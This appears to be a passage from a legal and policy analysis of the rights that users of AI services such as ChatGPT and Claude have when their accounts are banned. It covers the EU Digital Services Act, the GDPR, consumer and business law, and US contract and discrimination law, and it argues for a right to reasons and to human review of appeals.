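Under Article 17, the company must state the facts it relied on, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. It must do this by the time the restriction begins, so it can still act immediately. The reasons need only be as precise as "reasonably possible", which probably lets a company withhold the signal it used to detect the violation. But an email that mentions only a violation of "our policies" would not meet the requirement, because it gives neither the facts nor the rule.

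Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. The company must have qualified staff supervise the decision and may not leave it to software alone. If the user still disagrees, Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. If the platform loses, it pays the body's fees, and the user pays little or nothing either way. The body's decision isn't binding. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that only about half of the 24,000 disputes that Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, received in a year were within its scope.

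Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after warning them and only for a reasonable time. It does not create a general right to a warning.

These duties also apply only when the company acts because it objects to information the user provided. A request for malware is such information, but a user's country, payment card or choice of harness may not be. The Act might therefore not entitle a subscriber to reasons for a ban over a Russian passport or an OpenClaw login, even if the provider were a platform.

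### How the Act applies to ChatGPT and Claude

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's category of very large online search engines. It was the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The threshold for that tier is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

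The designation requires OpenAI to assess the risks its service poses to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers data, but it does little for a banned user. OpenAI does not have to run the complaint system that Article 20 requires of platforms, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

Even the Act's duties for search engines may not cover most conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests that asking ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while discussing whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Regulators could then examine wrongful bans as a general risk to users' rights, but that wouldn't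 entitle an individual user to an explanation.

Whether ChatGPT users have a right to reasons for an account closure under Article 17 depends on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that it is, because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build, called GPTs. They would also classify search engines as hosting services because they store queries, but they acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on this.

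The argument is more convincing for saved chats than for search queries. People expect ChatGPT to keep their conversations from last week, while hardly anybody asks a search engine to keep a query. The argument is weakest for the API, because a provider that keeps API requests for a while to look for misuse does so for its own purposes, and under zero data retention it doesn't store them at all. People who run agents in outside harnesses therefore have the weakest claim under the Act to be told why their account was closed.

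To be a platform, a service must also spread information to the public. OpenAI's catalogue of GPTs does this, unlike private chats. But both belong to the same account, so a user banned over a private chat also loses their published GPTs. It is an open question whether Article 20 then covers the whole ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their own duties vaguely. In its report for 2025, OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but does not say which. In its February 2026 overview, Anthropic describes blocking illegal links in web search but does not list the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act, so a banned user cannot tell from the overview whether Anthropic thinks it must give them reasons for the ban.

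Two duties that apply to all intermediary services deserve more attention. First, services must give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's contact point for EU users is an AI chat on its help site. Users can also call a toll-free American number, but it may not work from Europe. Second, services must report the "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools, which appeal totals don't show.

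### Data protection, unfair terms and business users

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a provider whether or not it is a platform. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, but must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human reconsider it. Losing an account could well be serious enough if the person needs it for work, but probably isn't if it is a free account used for recipes.

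Article 22 still applies when an employee gives a decision only a token review. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud, because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. A provider could have the same problem if its reviewers confirm nearly everything a monitor flags.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and to an explanation of the logic behind automated decisions covered by Article 22. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that believes this would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person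 may see. The same procedure would suit a provider that doesn't want to reveal how it detects hackers.

EU rules on unfair terms protect consumers from one-sided contracts. French law lists clauses that are always unfair, including any that let the business, but not the customer, end the contract at its discretion. That ban won't help most subscribers, because they can cancel whenever they like. A second French list covers clauses that courts presume unfair unless the business proves otherwise, including those that allow termination without reasonable notice. A provider could probably justify closing an account instantly during an attack, but it would be harder to justify doing so because the customer used a harness the provider doesn't allow.

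These rules don't protect people who use an account for their business. A separate EU law, Regulation 2019/1150, generally requires a platform to give 30 days' notice and reasons before it ends its service to a business that sells through it, with exceptions for repeated violations and the platform's legal duties. But the regulation covers only services that connect businesses with consumers, such as app stores. A developer who publishes in a provider's store might qualify, but one who builds an application on the API and sells it on their own website almost certainly doesn't.

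The regulation may not last, because the Commission has proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A June compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still included the repeal in its title. In late October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states had only just agreed on their position and still had to negotiate with Parliament. The regulation therefore remained in force at that point.

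### American contracts and their limits

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, and American courts have refused to treat large internet companies as governments. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube was still a private company even though many people depended on it for speech. A user has a better argument if an official pressured the provider into the ban, though mainly against the official. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

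Most other claims start from the contract, which usually gives the provider broad discretion. Anthropic's usage policy lets it close an account on suspicion. OpenAI's terms have long allowed it to act when a user breaks the rules or when their use could harm anyone.

The rules a user must follow can also be unclear. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activities and abuse of the platform, but their level of detail varied widely, and only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically prohibited developing weapons. Vague terms make it harder for banned users to prove that they followed them.

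The law limits this discretion somewhat. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, every contract carries a duty of good faith. A provider would probably breach that duty by inventing a violation to get rid of a critic, but probably not by making an honest mistake. Texas courts don't recognise the duty in most ordinary contracts. This could matter to xAI's customers, since Davidson and colleagues found that xAI's terms send disputes to Texas.

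A banned user with a good claim may still find it not worth pursuing. OpenAI's US terms have sent most disputes to private arbitration since 2023, although new users have had 30 days to opt out and can take small claims to court. Arbitration clauses usually forbid class actions, so thousands of people banned by the same faulty monitor would have to bring separate cases. Anthropic's consumer terms have sent disputes to the courts in San Francisco instead. OpenAI has also capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' payments, whichever is larger, so a subscriber who paid $20 a month for a year and lost $5,000 of work could recover at most $240.

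Consumer protection law can help users when a provider misleads them, for example by promising human review of every appeal and then letting software decide. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair practices, but individuals can't sue under the FTC Act and have to rely on state laws.

Discrimination law covers only certain grounds. A federal statute from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, and the Supreme Court has read it to cover discrimination based on ancestry or ethnicity. California also forbids businesses to discriminate by national origin or citizenship against people within its jurisdiction. Users banned over Russian passports might rely on these laws, but a provider would answer that it banned them because of sanctions or location rules.

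Providers may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that has often defeated claims over closed social media accounts. The law protects companies that decide what to do with other people's content, but it is much less certain to protect a company that stops selling access to its own model.

### Legal reasons to close more accounts

American sanctions law pushes providers to close accounts quickly. A company can owe a penalty for serving a prohibited customer even if it didn't know who the customer was. Export controls can have the same effect, as when the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two models from foreign nationals. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these laws requires a provider to treat a wrongly excluded user well.

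Article 18 of the DSA also requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life to promptly inform the authorities. Suspicion is a lower threshold than OpenAI's test of an imminent and credible threat. If ChatGPT is a hosting service, its European users gain a right to reasons, but OpenAI may also have to report more of them to the police.

Liability for known misuse may put even more pressure on providers. British Columbia brought its lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge in California. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), that state's supreme court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Extending this duty to providers would be a big step, because a therapist knows each patient personally and usually has a few dozen, while OpenAI has over a billion users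 and its reviewers see only fragments of their lives.

Such a duty could also discourage careful review. If a provider becomes liable once an employee reads a worrying conversation, it can protect itself by having employees read fewer conversations, or by reporting every user whose conversation they read. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting providers that follow a reasonable written procedure, even when they misjudge a case.

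Canada faces the same choice. Its proposed Online Harms Act, which lapsed in January 2025, would have regulated social media but not private messages, so the same bill, if revived unchanged, would not cover a conversation like the one OpenAI flagged. A law written for such conversations would have to set a threshold for reporting. If it penalised providers only for failing to report people who went on to attack, they would report too many people.

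Leaving a flagged account open can cost a provider far more than wrongly closing it. Suppose a provider leaves 10,000 flagged accounts open and one leads to a $10 million judgment. The expected liability is $1,000 per account, over four times the $240 that the subscriber in the earlier example could recover for a wrongful ban. A provider that considered only its legal costs would close all 10,000 accounts.

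### The same email in France and in Texas

Suppose two people subscribe for private use, one in France for €20 a month and one in Texas for $20. Each receives an email saying only that their account broke the provider's policies.

The French subscriber can ask for the reasons under Article 17 of the DSA, but the provider may reply that the article doesn't apply. Their rights under the GDPR are firmer. They can request their data, and they can request a human review if software alone made the decision and the loss is serious enough. If the provider ignores them, they can complain to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Irish regulators would probably lead the case, because OpenAI and Anthropic both serve Europe through Irish subsidiaries. The subscriber can also sue in a French court for a refund or damages, even if the contract names a court elsewhere.

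A user whose account is closed would probably get their data, and perhaps a reason for the closure, after a month or more. Getting the account back would take longer. A French judge can order urgent measures, but a lawyer would cost more than years of subscription fees.

The Texan has no general right to a reason for the closure. A Texas law requires large social media companies to explain removed posts and offer an appeal, but it covers services whose main purpose is to let users post and communicate with one another, so it doesn't apply to a private chatbot. The state's privacy law entitles the Texan to a copy of their personal data, normally within 45 days, although only the attorney general can enforce it. If the provider misled them, they can bring a claim under the Texas consumer protection statute after giving 60 days' notice, unless the contract's choice of another state's law prevents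 it. The practical way to seek a refund is through a local justice court, which hears claims of up to $20,000.

Both subscribers can therefore probably recover their data and perhaps some money. The French subscriber has a better chance of learning why the account was closed and having a person reconsider the decision. Neither can count on getting the account back before they need a replacement.

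If both were freelancers who used the account for work, the French freelancer would lose the protection of consumer law but keep their rights under the GDPR. The Texan would keep their claim under the state consumer statute, which also protects small businesses, but the Texas privacy law covers people only in their private capacity.

### Whether model users should have the rights of platform users

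Under current European law, when a social network removes a user's holiday photo, that user can have a clearer right to an explanation than a programmer who loses access to the AI model all their tools depend on. The strongest argument for extending platform users' rights to customers of AI providers is that the programmer has more to lose, and giving reasons takes the provider little effort.

One objection is that calling a chatbot a platform could protect the provider when the model's answers cause harm. As Stan explains, platform law generally shields companies from liability for content because users uploaded it. The platform label would suggest that the model's answers are also somebody else's content. Lawmakers can avoid this by writing the procedural rights into a separate law on model access, without that liability shield.

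Another objection is that a chatbot's rules are harder to state than a social network's. Joan Barata, a legal scholar interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, pointed out that some of an AI chat's content policies exist only "at the technical level" and not as written rules. This is a good reason not to demand an explanation for every refused request, but it doesn't justify closing an account without one, because people can't be expected to obey unwritten rules.

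Outside review is harder to transfer to AI providers. An independent body would have to read conversations about weapons or malware, some containing working instructions, so its reviewers would need security clearance for the most dangerous subjects. Social media platforms already fail to give outside reviewers the content in most suspension cases. Cost is less of an obstacle. If a tenth of the roughly 356,000 appeals that Anthropic did not grant in the first half of 2026 went to an outside body at a hypothetical fee of $100 each, the fees would total about $3.6 million.

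People who run networks of fake accounts would also claim any new right. Article 17 already has an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, and a law on model access could include a similar one for accounts that a provider can show belong to such a network.

A rule that copied the DSA's wording might not cover bans over location, payment or the use of a third-party harness. Users should have the right to an explanation and to a human decision on appeal whenever a provider closes their account, whatever the grounds.
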